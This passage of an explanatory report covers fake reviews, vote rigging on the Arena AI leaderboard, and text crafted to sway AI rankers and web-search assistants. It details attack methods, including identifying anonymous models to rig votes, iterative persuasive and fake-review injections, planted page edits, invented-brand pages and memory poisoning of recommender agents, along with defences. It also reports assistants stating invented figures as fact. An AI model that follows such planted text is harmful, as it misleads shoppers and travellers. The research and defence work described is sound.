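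For the same reason, the 73 percent rise in removals between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that fake reviews grew by 73 percent. TechInformed reports that software made 90 percent of the removals in 2024, and that it removed 53 percent more reviews than in 2023, which implies that its share in 2023 was about 80 percent. Its share in 2025 was 91 percent, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Software therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the latest increase. Better detection could explain much of that, though Trustpilot also warns that bad actors are using AI to deceive on a larger scale.

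### Reviews written by AI

The largest expense in the trade in fake Amazon reviews was the product itself, not the writing, so AI changes the cheaper end of the market more. According to He and colleagues, Amazon's filters were more likely to catch earlier fakes written by bots or by low-paid workers with limited English. Language models remove the clue of poor English. In the Singapore case, AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that the supplier allegedly offered both AI-generated reviews and reviewers recruited on the messaging service Telegram, along with a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings.

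Trustpilot's 91 percent is the share of removals that software made, though some reports describe it as the share of fakes that the software caught. It does not measure how well software recognises AI-written reviews, because it leaves out any that both the software and the staff missed.

A fair test of how well readers spot fake reviews would mix reviews known to be AI-written with reviews from confirmed customers, and count both the fakes readers believe and the real reviews they reject. A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 11 percent of reviews are fake, a reader could trust every review and still be correct 89 percent of the time without spotting one fake. NewsIreland.EU reports that 71 percent of Irish people are concerned about what is real online, but that figure doesn't measure how often they judge correctly.

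Even a perfect detector of AI text would miss the false reviews that paid reviewers in the Facebook groups wrote in their own words, and it may flag an honest review that a satisfied customer asked a chatbot to tidy up. Platforms often can't tell from the wording whether an opinion is real, so they also look at who posted a review and when.

Many shoppers may not read the reviews at all, but a bought review can still influence them through an AI assistant. Business Quarter reports a survey of 504 British consumers who rely on reviews, in which 88 percent of those who use AI for shopping research said they would trust an AI summary based on independent review sites. The survey was done for Trustpilot, which has an interest in the result.

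### Law and enforcement

Most recent laws treat fake reviews as deception of consumers, and authorities can act against the sellers, the suppliers of reviews or the platforms. The American rule targets companies that buy, sell or post fakes. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seek compensation for consumers and civil penalties of up to $50,000 from those who break it knowingly. The FTC had acted before the rule existed, for example in 2019 against a company that bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement.

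A $50,000 penalty deters sellers only if they expect to pay it often enough. In the earlier example, a campaign of 100 reviews earned about $2,060, so it would become unprofitable only if the chance of a full penalty were over 4 percent. With some 13,000 requests a day in the Facebook groups alone, an agency that brings individual cases is unlikely to reach that rate. Many sellers are also in China, where an American penalty is hard to collect. He and colleagues found American trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products they studied, and 84 percent of those were in China.

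British law therefore also puts duties on any company that publishes customer reviews, not only specialist sites. Since April 2025, these companies have had to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive. A platform within reach of the courts can become responsible for sellers who are not. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

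The European Union has used negotiation backed by the threat of fines. The European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) announces that national consumer authorities accepted commitments from Temu, an online marketplace, on 26 November 2026. Temu promised to check reviews with a detector before publication, provide an easy way to report suspicious ones, and explain how it calculates star ratings. If it breaks these commitments, the authorities can fine it up to 4 percent or more of its annual turnover in the countries concerned.

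Checking reviews before publication is the most useful of these promises, since it could close the gap of weeks or months in which Amazon's sellers profited. How useful it is depends on how many fakes the detector recognises, which the commitments don't specify. The process was also slow, as the authorities had first told Temu about its breaches in November 2024.

On 30 September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer commission announced its largest investigation of fake reviews. According to CNA's *Around 100 businesses caught buying fake reviews* (2026), about 100 businesses had bought reviews from the sole director of Reputifly, a digital marketing firm. In the first phase, 45 of them admitted it. These businesses and the supplier have to stop the practice, remove the reviews, and display a public apology online and offline for six months (CNA, *45 businesses, 1 fake review provider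 required to issue public apology*, 2026).

Investigators use their time better by pursuing a supplier than by pursuing sellers one by one, because one supplier's records can expose 100 buyers. The apology also increases L by reducing customers' trust, which is probably the loss that hurts a local business most. Platforms can impose a similar penalty by putting warnings on business pages. Trustpilot had 10,338 active warnings in 2025, 20 percent more than a year earlier.

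There is little evidence on whether any of this deters sellers. Trustpilot removed more fakes in the year Britain's ban took effect, but attempts could still have fallen if it detected a larger share of them. In Singapore, the video with listings at one to two dollars a review came out the day after the commission's announcement. One case had therefore not ended the trade, though a day is too soon to judge the effect on buyers.

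The clearest measurement of the effect of removing fake reviews comes from Amazon's purge. Sellers caught in it saw their sales rank worsen after paying for reviews, while those who bought reviews at other times gained sales. Quick removal takes away the benefit of fake reviews without any need to find the seller, prove intent or collect a fine. Products kept their better search positions after the campaigns, so He et al. suggest that Amazon could also lower the positions of products whose sellers it catches, which needs no court either.

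## Votes that rank AI models

The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it side by side without their names, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into a score for each model and publishes the ranking. A high place is good publicity, so developers and their supporters have a motive to cheat, as do people who bet on the ranking in prediction markets. One anonymous bettor claimed in an online forum to have made thousands of dollars by rigging votes. The operators replied that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out such votes, and the bettor's claim remains unverified.

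### From votes to scores

The gap between two models' scores determines how often one should beat the other. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula. If r is a model's score, model a beats model b with probability

W(a,b) = 1/(1 + 10^((r(b) − r(a))/400))

Models with equal scores each win half of their contests. If a leads by 50 points, the exponent is −0.125, the power of ten is 0.75, and a wins 1/1.75 of the contests, or 57 percent. If a leads by 400 points, it wins 91 percent.

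The site calculates all the scores together, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. With these scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

This balance determines how much one false vote changes a score. Between evenly matched models, one point of score is worth about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so a model with 10,000 votes would need about 14.4 more wins to gain a point. A false win gives it half a win more than predicted, which raises its score by about 0.035 points if the other scores stay the same. For a model with n votes, the gain is roughly 347/n points, so honest votes dilute false ones, as they do in an average star rating.

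### Recognising a model by its answers

Hiding the models' names is the main protection against manipulation, because voters who can't tell which model wrote an answer can't favour one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. If a voter can recognise a model from its answers, the site is vulnerable to the same push and nuke attacks as any other rating system.

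Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tried to recognise seven models by asking them "Who are you?" The answers revealed the model's name or maker more than 90 percent of the time. But they usually revealed only the family, such as Llama, and the site already discarded votes when a model named itself.

Their better method was to put the same ordinary question to 22 models, 50 times each, and train a simple classifier to tell one model's answers from the others' by counting words. With well-chosen questions, the classifier was more than 95 percent accurate for most models. Questions about mathematics, or in languages other than English, worked especially well. Even using only the length of an answer was more accurate than guessing.

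A developer can recognise its own model more easily, either by logging every answer the model gives and looking for a match, or by training the model to respond to a certain question in a way that only the developer would notice. The site also reveals both models' names after each vote, which gives attackers labelled examples for training a classifier.

### How many votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's operators, some of whom were co-authors, and tested the attack offline on about 1.67 million past votes. In their simulation, the classifier was 95 percent accurate. The attacker voted for or against the target whenever the classifier recognised it, and otherwise did not vote. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts. The table shows some of the results.

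| Change in the target's place | Votes on the target | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

They put the number of votes needed at roughly a thousand. Among the top five models, moving a model one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The hardest model to move already had 77,509 votes, far more than nearby models, which fits the rule that false votes have less effect as honest ones accumulate.

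The number of prompts is a better measure of the effort. With 129 models drawn at about equal rates, a given model appears in one contest in 64, so an attacker needs about 64 prompts for each useful vote. If the classifier wrongly detects the target in 5 percent of the contests that don't include it, false alarms outnumber correct detections by about three to one. Those mistaken votes would mostly be spread across many models, so they would do the target little harm but would make the attacker's voting record look stranger.

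### Why it pays to vote in every contest

Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to study how an attacker could use contests in which the target doesn't appear. Voting in every contest worked much better than voting only on the target. For a target starting in 92nd place, 5,000 rigged votes gained five places with the first strategy and one with the second. With 50,000 votes, the gains were 22 and 13 places. These vote totals count every contest the attacker entered, so they correspond to the prompts in the table above, not the votes.

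The scoring formula explains the difference. Rank depends on the gaps between scores, so lowering a rival's score helps the target as much as raising the target's score. Suppose a rival with 10,000 votes is five points ahead of the target and meets a model 200 points weaker than itself. The formula predicts that the rival will win 76 percent of the time. A false vote for the weaker model gives the rival 0.76 fewer wins than predicted, which lowers its score by about 0.053 points. About 95 of these votes would erase the five-point lead, and the weaker model would still rank far below the target.

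The target's own score can also rise without any new votes on it. If an attacker raises the score of a model that the target has often beaten, those old wins count for more when the scores are next calculated, and the target's score rises too. Min and colleagues ran one test in which the target never appeared in a new contest. Voting only on the target then had no effect, but 20,000 votes on other models still raised it five or six places.

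An attacker who votes in every contest has to recognise all the models. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 models, and it named the right one about 79 percent of the time. In a smaller simulation with those models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker raised the target model by about five places on average with access to the full voting history, and by about three with only the public scores. An attacker who recognised the target perfectly, but voted only in contests that included it, raised it by about two.

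According to the paper's abstract, manipulation takes "only hundreds of new votes". The averages above come to about a thousand votes per place gained for the first 5,000 votes, so hundreds are probably enough only for a small gain or a favourable target. Places in the middle of a long list are also easier to gain than places at the top, where models have more votes.

### What the protections add to the cost

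Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated what an attack costs with a simple formula. If an attacker sends N prompts and each account may send m, the cost is

(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of a prompt + cost of the classifier

The estimated cost of the classifier is at most $440, which covers collecting 50 answers to each of 200 questions from each of 30 models. If the site had no protections, an attacker would need only one account and could send prompts almost for free, so the classifier would be nearly the whole cost of the attack. The real site already had bot checks, limits on use and a search for suspicious voters, and in January 2025 its operators were adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

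The next table applies the formula to the most expensive attack in the simulation, which used 206,000 prompts to move the fifth-ranked model to first place. The assumed prices are ten cents per account, which is the average price of a phone verification for X, and a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA solved.

| Protection | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Login, with 50 prompts per account | $412 for 4,120 accounts |
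| Login, with 4 prompts per account | $5,150 for 51,500 accounts |
| A CAPTCHA for every prompt | $206 |
| No credit for repeated questions | About $453,000 |

Getting past logins and CAPTCHAs therefore costs an attacker less than many advertising campaigns. A limit of four prompts would be harsh, although the average user in the data had cast only 3.5 votes. Logins may also change who takes part, since some people prefer to stay anonymous.

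Refusing to count repeated questions would be a much stronger defence if every new question needed its own classifier, at $2.20 each, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on questions it had not seen in training, so an attacker would not have to pay again for each one. It was trained on 4,000 answers per model, or 100,000 in all, which would cost about $256 at the highest price Huang, Nasr and colleagues used and the answer length they assumed.

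The operators can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed calculating how probable an account's votes would be if it judged like an ordinary user, then comparing the result with simulated honest accounts. The site treats the account as suspicious if fewer than 1 percent of the simulated accounts have votes as improbable. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was not in the comparison. It failed when they followed the public ranking in those comparisons, because their votes then resembled those of ordinary users.

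To catch these attackers, the site could show each user slightly altered scores. Anyone who copied them would make recognisable mistakes, but honest visitors would see a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues found another way to evade the test when the scores are unaltered. When their attacker cast about 20 percent of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, and the attack lost less than 15 percent of its effect. An attacker who spreads votes over many accounts also leaves less evidence in each.

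A site can instead filter individual votes. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote against a model that the formula gave at least a 70 percent chance of winning. Their attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with ten without the filter. The filter would also remove many honest votes, because a model with a 70 percent chance of winning should still lose 30 percent of its contests.

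### Testing many versions in private

A developer can gain an advantage even if every vote is honest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions under code names, publish the score of one and keep the rest private. They found that between January and March 2025 Meta tested 27 such versions, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. As when a seller invites only happy customers to write reviews, the opinions are honest but the public sees a selected result.

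Picking the best of several scores raises the result because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between two scores that differ by chance will still publish the higher one. The size of the effect matters more. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions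 were assumed to vary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. The bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score were 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, it would be about one point too high after 27,000.

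The larger gains in the simulation come from versions that really differ. Arena considers these gains legitimate because it wants to help developers find their best models. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes, or the one the public gets. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please human voters, according to a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). They added the downloadable version separately. Willison also criticised the operators' first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for avoiding its point about choosing the best of many private scores.

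Singh and colleagues also argued that the biggest companies learn more from Arena than others do. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of its data, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received 29.7 percent. They found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so it doesn't measure the gain with human voters. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

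### The site and its protections in 2026

Arena is now a company, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that it had collected more than 10 million votes and reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026 by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks, which makes outside checks on its data more important.

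According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in September 2025 to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 to apply more consistently its filter for answers that reveal a model's identity. Arena has not published how many rigged votes these filters catch. The front page offers free accounts, but neither the *FAQ* nor the site's evaluation policy requires users to log in for their votes to count. The *FAQ* invites users to vote as often as they like, although the site may still limit automated use.

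LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the ranking from July 2025. In 2026 its *FAQ* mentions only sharing a portion of them. Publishing all the votes would let outsiders look for rigging, but it would also give attackers the voting history that made Min and colleagues' attack more effective.

As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test multiple versions of a model and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but it has adopted neither proposal. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label after release until it collects enough new votes. A developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing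 that the tested model is the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

The leading scores are now very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, put the top three models, all from Anthropic, at 1,507, 1,505 and 1,504 points in early September 2026, and the top ten within 15 points. The first had 27,189 votes, so by the rule of 347/n, about 160 false losses would cancel its two-point lead. Raising a model with that many votes by 15 points would take about 1,200 false wins. Both figures are rough because the voting site now adjusts for writing style and for how often it draws each model. The report treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, and readers who do the same are harder to mislead with a small attack.

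The site has also begun to use signals other than votes. Its Agent Arena ranking, launched in June 2026, covers models that carry out tasks and is based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or correcting the model. To manipulate it, an attacker would have to fake a working session rather than just click on an answer. But hiding the models' names would offer less protection wherever users choose the model themselves.

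## Text written to sway AI systems that rank and recommend

Some shopping sites and chat assistants use an AI ranker, a language model that reads the texts of several products or pages and orders them or recommends a few. An ordinary search first picks the candidates, often about ten. The model then receives the user's question and the candidates' texts and returns a list.

Swaying an AI ranker with text is much simpler than faking ratings. The ranker has no formula that limits the weight of a single text, and the seller writes the product's description, so a few added sentences can be enough, without any fake accounts. Unlike data poisoning, the attack leaves the model unchanged and works only while the text is in the model's input.

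### What the attacker controls

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for shopping sites. The attacker controls one listing among about ten and may rewrite it or add to it, but cannot change the other listings, the shopper's question or the model, and does not know what defence the site uses. The attacker can submit trial texts to a ranker and see the resulting order, but not the model's inner workings (black-box access). The attack succeeds if the listing enters the top k places (k was three in most tests). Shoppers read the same listing, so the attacker prefers text that sounds normal.

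When an assistant searches the web, the attacker also needs a page that the search will find. Link spam is one way to do this, but there are easier ones, such as posting on an established site. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, ran Chinese-language searches for 225 products and kept the top ten usable pages for each. At least 52 percent of the first-placed pages came from forums, blogs and other sites where any account holder can publish. Such a page ranks well because of the site's standing, regardless of who wrote it.

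In March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed companies that sell influence over AI recommendations. Luo and Chen report that, by planting fake reviews online, these companies could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours.

### Where honest optimisation ends

Editing text so that AI systems show it more prominently is called generative engine optimisation. The methods range from ordinary copy-editing to outright deception.

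| Kind of text | How it can raise a product's place |
|---|---|
| Honest rewriting | Clearer wording of true facts helps the model match the product to the question |
| Persuasive or false claims | Invented statistics, expert quotations or one-sided comparisons give the model reasons to prefer the product |
| False reviews and badges | Made-up testimonials, ratings and awards look like other people's judgements |
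| Hidden instructions | Commands addressed to the model sit where visitors won't see them, for example in a page's metadata |
| Optimised strings | Software searches for a sequence of words or characters that raises the rank, even if it makes no sense to a reader |

Researchers disagree about which ways of rewriting text are honest. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies ten rewriting styles as "white-hat", including the addition of statistics, quotations and citations. Yu and colleagues class the same three additions as manipulative because they "fabricate or inflate". The disagreement arises because researchers tell a language model to add statistics to a product description but give it no data, so it has to make them up. The same technique can inform buyers if a seller adds a real test result, or manipulate the ranking if the result is invented.

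Keyword stuffing is harder to classify. Repeating an accurate keyword thirty times adds no false claim to a page, so it is not manipulation in the sense used here, though a platform can reasonably ban it as spam.

### Comparing the methods

Earlier studies each used their own data, instructions and scoring. Nimase and colleagues therefore tested 15 methods under the same conditions. They took 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and made every item the target once, for 729 targets. Models favour some positions in a list, so the researchers showed the model each list in ten random orders and took the target's median rank. They measured

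gain = (rank before − rank after)/(length of the list − 1)

A product that climbs from last to first scores 1, and each place in a list of ten is worth 0.11. The table shows some results for the main ranker, the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | What the attacker uses | Average gain | Targets moved into first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings (RAF) | The model's internal weights | 0.026 | 6% |
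| Optimised strings (StealthRank) | The model's internal weights | 0.031 | 10% |
| Persuasive text, written once by an AI | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% |
| Rewriting in an authoritative tone | Nothing | 0.083 | 9% |
| Adding quotations | Nothing | 0.105 | 15% |
| Combining all rewriting styles | Nothing | 0.125 | 22% |
| Persuasive text, improved by trial and error (TAP) | The rankings the system returns | 0.179 | 24% |

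TAP's gain is about 1.6 places in a list of ten. The attackers with the most access did worst because the software tuned their strings to one set of ranking instructions and the test used another. Real attackers usually don't know a platform's instructions either, but strings tuned to the right instructions might do much better. Persuasive text carried over more easily. The texts that TAP developed on Llama gained 0.160 and 0.187 on two other open models and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini, while neither kind of optimised string in the table gained more than 0.034 on any of the four language models.

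The scoring method can affect the measured gain more than the attack does. The same StealthRank texts gained 0.25 on average under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one. The two scripts format the list and word the question differently, among other things, and Nimase and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. Gains from different papers are therefore not comparable.

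Honest polishing that made a description more fluent, simpler or more technical gained at most 0.02, or a fifth of a place in a list of ten. Yu and colleagues found similarly small gains with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker. On 480 Amazon searches, the target reached the top three 7.1 percent of the time with its original text and 7 to 9 percent after a single rewrite, even when the rewrite invented quotations or sources.

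Arguments are far more effective when the attacker refines them against the ranker. Yu and colleagues used an existing attack called CORE, which keeps rewriting an added passage until the target product ranks first or five attempts have failed. One version adds step-by-step reasoning that ends in choosing the product, and the other adds a fake customer review comparing it with rival products. Across 576 searches, the target was in the top three 16.5 percent of the time without an attack, 47 percent with added reasoning and 67 percent with a fake review. One car hose rose from tenth place to first after its listing gained a fake review that described trying several hoses and criticised two rivals by name.

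### Editing one page that an assistant reads

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that answer from web pages in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in particular cities and saved the pages the search returned. They then chose a real business to promote, which was missing from the original answer in seven of the eight combinations of question and model.

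For each combination, they edited a saved copy of one page that mentioned the business. An attacking model proposed edits, the assistant answered from the edited set of pages, and the attacking model received the new rank before trying again, up to 20 times. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, which determined where the edits went and what form they took.

The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The first attempt succeeded in only 10 percent of trials, so an attacker gains a lot from testing edits. Caville and colleagues then replayed each successful edit in ten new sessions, and the business came first 80.5 percent of the time (94 percent for Haiku and 58 percent for Sonnet). It never came first in 160 replays with the unedited pages.

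The overall success rate of 50 percent combines two stages. In the first, tests of all 23 techniques succeeded 43 percent of the time. In the second, tests of eight of the more successful techniques on new questions succeeded 69 percent of the time. Eight combinations are too few to estimate how often such edits would work in general.

Plain claims and ready-made lists in a page's visible text put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions to the model did so in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes recognised the instructions as planted and named the page they came from. It did not reliably do this for false claims, which look like ordinary web text.

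In one trial, the edits were in the link descriptions on a tour operator's own page. When the edits added general praise, the assistant gave the operator an honourable mention. When they added invented review figures, in the same format as those the assistant had cited for rivals, it ranked the operator second and attributed the figures to the business. The operator dropped off the list when the claim was repeated across many links. With fewer repetitions it came first, and the assistant stated the invented figures as fact, so a traveller could no longer tell that they came from the operator.

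Caville and colleagues warn that, unlike their replay of stored pages, a live search product may return other pages, reorder them, or filter out or alter the edited text before the model reads it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an edit only once the model has read the page. An attacker on the live web would also have to get the edited text to the model, so the overall success rate would probably be lower. They tested only Anthropic's models because its interface let them capture the text of pages and supply it again as search results.

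### Recommending brands that do not exist

Luo and Chen built the FORGE benchmark to test whether assistants would recommend a brand that doesn't exist. They saved ten search results for each of 225 products and, on some of the pages, replaced the name of the most prominent real brand with an invented one. They changed nothing else, so whatever the page had said about the real brand now described the invented one. They counted the attack as successful if the assistant's answer named the invented brand.

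Altering the top three pages fooled all 12 models, in an average of 42.7 percent of answers. The rate ranged from 13.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8 percent for the most vulnerable model. The invented brand was the first recommendation in 57 percent of the answers in which a model was fooled. In 275 tests with unaltered pages, no model named an invented brand.

Luo and Chen tested whether a single altered page could fool six open models, using 45 electronics and household products. The page fooled the models in 2 to 27 percent of cases when it was placed first, and in 1 to 4 percent when it was lower down. The models had done best on these product types in the main test, so a single page might fool them more often on others.

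The invented brand appeared in 82 percent of answers about dining, 60 percent of those about food supplements and 23 percent of those about phones and computers. To see why, Luo and Chen asked the models to name brands without giving them any pages. The more the models' answers agreed on the real brands in a category, the less often false pages got the invented brand into their answers (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories). A model can compare an unfamiliar phone brand with the main makers in its training data, but it has much less information about local restaurants, where users probably also need more help.

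Models recommended the invented brand more often with reasoning switched on, by 18 percentage points for one model and 9 for another. However, when models noticed the brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Brief reasoning seems to make a model more likely to accept the false evidence, though longer scrutiny sometimes exposes it. Answers that recommended the brand also contained between 1.5 and 11 times as many claims of popularity as those that didn't. Two leading models justified recommending an invented screen protector by citing community recommendations that appeared on none of the pages.

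The experiment assumes that the attacker can get pages into the top results, and its strongest results require three such pages. The researchers also removed the real brand's name, which an attacker who publishes a new page cannot do. The effect was weaker on average when they only added a promotional paragraph to the page, and stronger for 11 of the 12 models when they replaced the whole page with an invented review.

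### Recommenders built from many agents

Some experimental recommenders give every user and every item its own AI agent with a written memory. In AgentCF, one such system for films, a user's agent compares a few films in each round, then the films' agents revise their descriptions and the user's agent updates its notes. A false statement can therefore pass from one film's description into a user's notes, and then into another film's description.

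Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, planted false content in a quarter of the agents and measured the share of initially clean agents that picked it up (see table). They varied how many films each user's agent saw per round and how many films the 100 users shared. With fewer films, each one reaches more users. They also tested G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, which stops suspected agents from passing anything on.

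| Films per round | Films in catalogue | Users' agents | With G-Safeguard | Films' agents | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 31.6% | 3.3% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 32.2% | 5.9% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 100 | 30.3% | 5.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 22.4% | 3.9% | 48.0% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 50 | 30.3% | 11.2% | 76.9% | 56.4% |

More connections spread the false content further among the films' agents but made little consistent difference to the users' agents. Extra contacts also expose an agent to honest information, which helps it correct its memory. The defence protected users' agents well but films' agents poorly, and in the first row it gave the films no protection. Three other defences had uneven results. BlindGuard, which learns only from normal behaviour, gave films' agents little protection except in the smallest catalogue. Hu and colleagues suggest that it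 struggles because some films have many more contacts than others.

The wording of an attack also affected how long it lasted. When agents rewrote their memories in new words, they corrected small distortions of spelling and wording without being asked, but kept false statements that made sense.

These results come from one film dataset, and a quarter of all agents is far more than a seller with one listing would control. With 10 percent, the spread was slower and fewer agents were affected.

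### Detecting persuasion

SCI-Defense looks for text that argues instead of describing. A language model acts as judge and scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices:

- appeals to authority
- appeals to popularity
- urgency
- comparisons that disparage rivals
- a story or chain of reasoning that leads to a verdict

The overall score is whichever is higher, a weighted average of the five or a boost from the strongest device. If the strongest device scores m, and m is at least 0.65, the boost is

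0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

The system flags any listing that scores 0.55 or higher. A listing whose strongest persuasive device scores 0.7 gets 0.53 overall and passes, while one whose strongest device scores 0.8 gets 0.59 and is flagged. In practice the boost from the strongest device decides almost every case, so the site can tell a seller which device led to the flag. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and for listings that claim to be relevant to everything. Flagged listings go to the bottom of the ranking.

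In Yu and colleagues' test, SCI-Defense caught 89.6 percent of the CORE attacks that added reasoning and 96.2 percent of those that added reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a target into the top three. On informational web pages it caught only 50 and 77 percent respectively, because arguments for a web page sound less like a sales pitch. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. However, a larger model from the same family did equally well as judge.

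Simpler defences blocked about as many attacks as SCI-Defense but hurt honest sellers more. Paraphrasing every listing pushed 4.0 percent of honest items out of the top three, and cutting each listing to 500 characters pushed out 4.5 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for SCI-Defense.

A false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent would still affect many honest listings on a large site. If 100 of 10,000 listings contained a CORE-style attack, SCI-Defense would flag about 93 of them and about 119 of the 9,900 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged listings would be honest. Yu and colleagues recommend human review and a right of appeal.

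Attackers who adapt evade detection more often, but their texts become less effective. When the long CORE texts were shortened so that the listings were no longer than honest ones, they reached the top three in 17.5 to 19 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent at full length. SCI-Defense reduced that only to 15 to 19 percent. A looser threshold cut one version's success rate from 17.5 to 5.4 percent but doubled the false alarms to 2.5 percent. The defence also caught only 26 percent of texts that subtly blended several devices, and under 1 percent of those that listed every possible use for a product.

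SCI-Defense also misses many false claims, because its judge doesn't check whether they are true. It caught 70 percent of rewrites with invented quotations but only 13 percent of those with invented sources and 3 percent of those with invented statistics. It flagged 1.7 percent of honest style rewrites, close to its normal error rate. An attacker who knows the five devices could try to stay just below the threshold for each. Yu and colleagues leave a full test of this to future work.

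Nimase and colleagues gave their judge a broader question: does any part of a description seem written to move it up a ranking instead of helping shoppers? At a threshold that flagged 6 percent of original descriptions, the judge caught 74 percent of the rewrites with added statistics but only 10 percent of the authoritative ones. It caught 60 percent of TAP's texts when Llama wrote them and 22 percent when a larger model did. The larger model's texts kept about three quarters of their gain.

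Adding a filter for promotional words caught more attacks but raised the share of honest descriptions flagged to 10 percent. Thresholds also transferred badly between catalogues. One threshold flagged 5 percent of honest descriptions in four datasets but 43 percent in the fifth. A site would have to calibrate its detector on its own listings, and probably separately for each department.

### Protecting assistants that search the web

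Luo and Chen tried four defences against invented brands. The simplest was an instruction to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources. It raised the share of answers in which models were fooled by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They think the instruction makes a model pay attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored.

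Two filters screened the brands in the finished answer. One kept only brands that the model could have named without reading any pages, and the other kept only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages. The first removed the invented brand in 95 percent of cases but also removed 68 percent of legitimate recommendations. The second removed the invented brand in 90 percent of cases and 63 percent of legitimate recommendations. New businesses would suffer most, because the model could not name them unaided and few pages mention them. An attacker could get past the second filter by planting a brand on four pages.

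The fourth defence reordered the pages before the model read them, putting edited publications first, then shops, then forums and blogs. This reduced the share of fooled answers from 50.4 to 42.1 percent on the six open models and discarded no legitimate recommendations. However, it removed only about a sixth of the false recommendations, and a seller who got a paid article into an edited publication would benefit from the new order.

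### Counting each claim once

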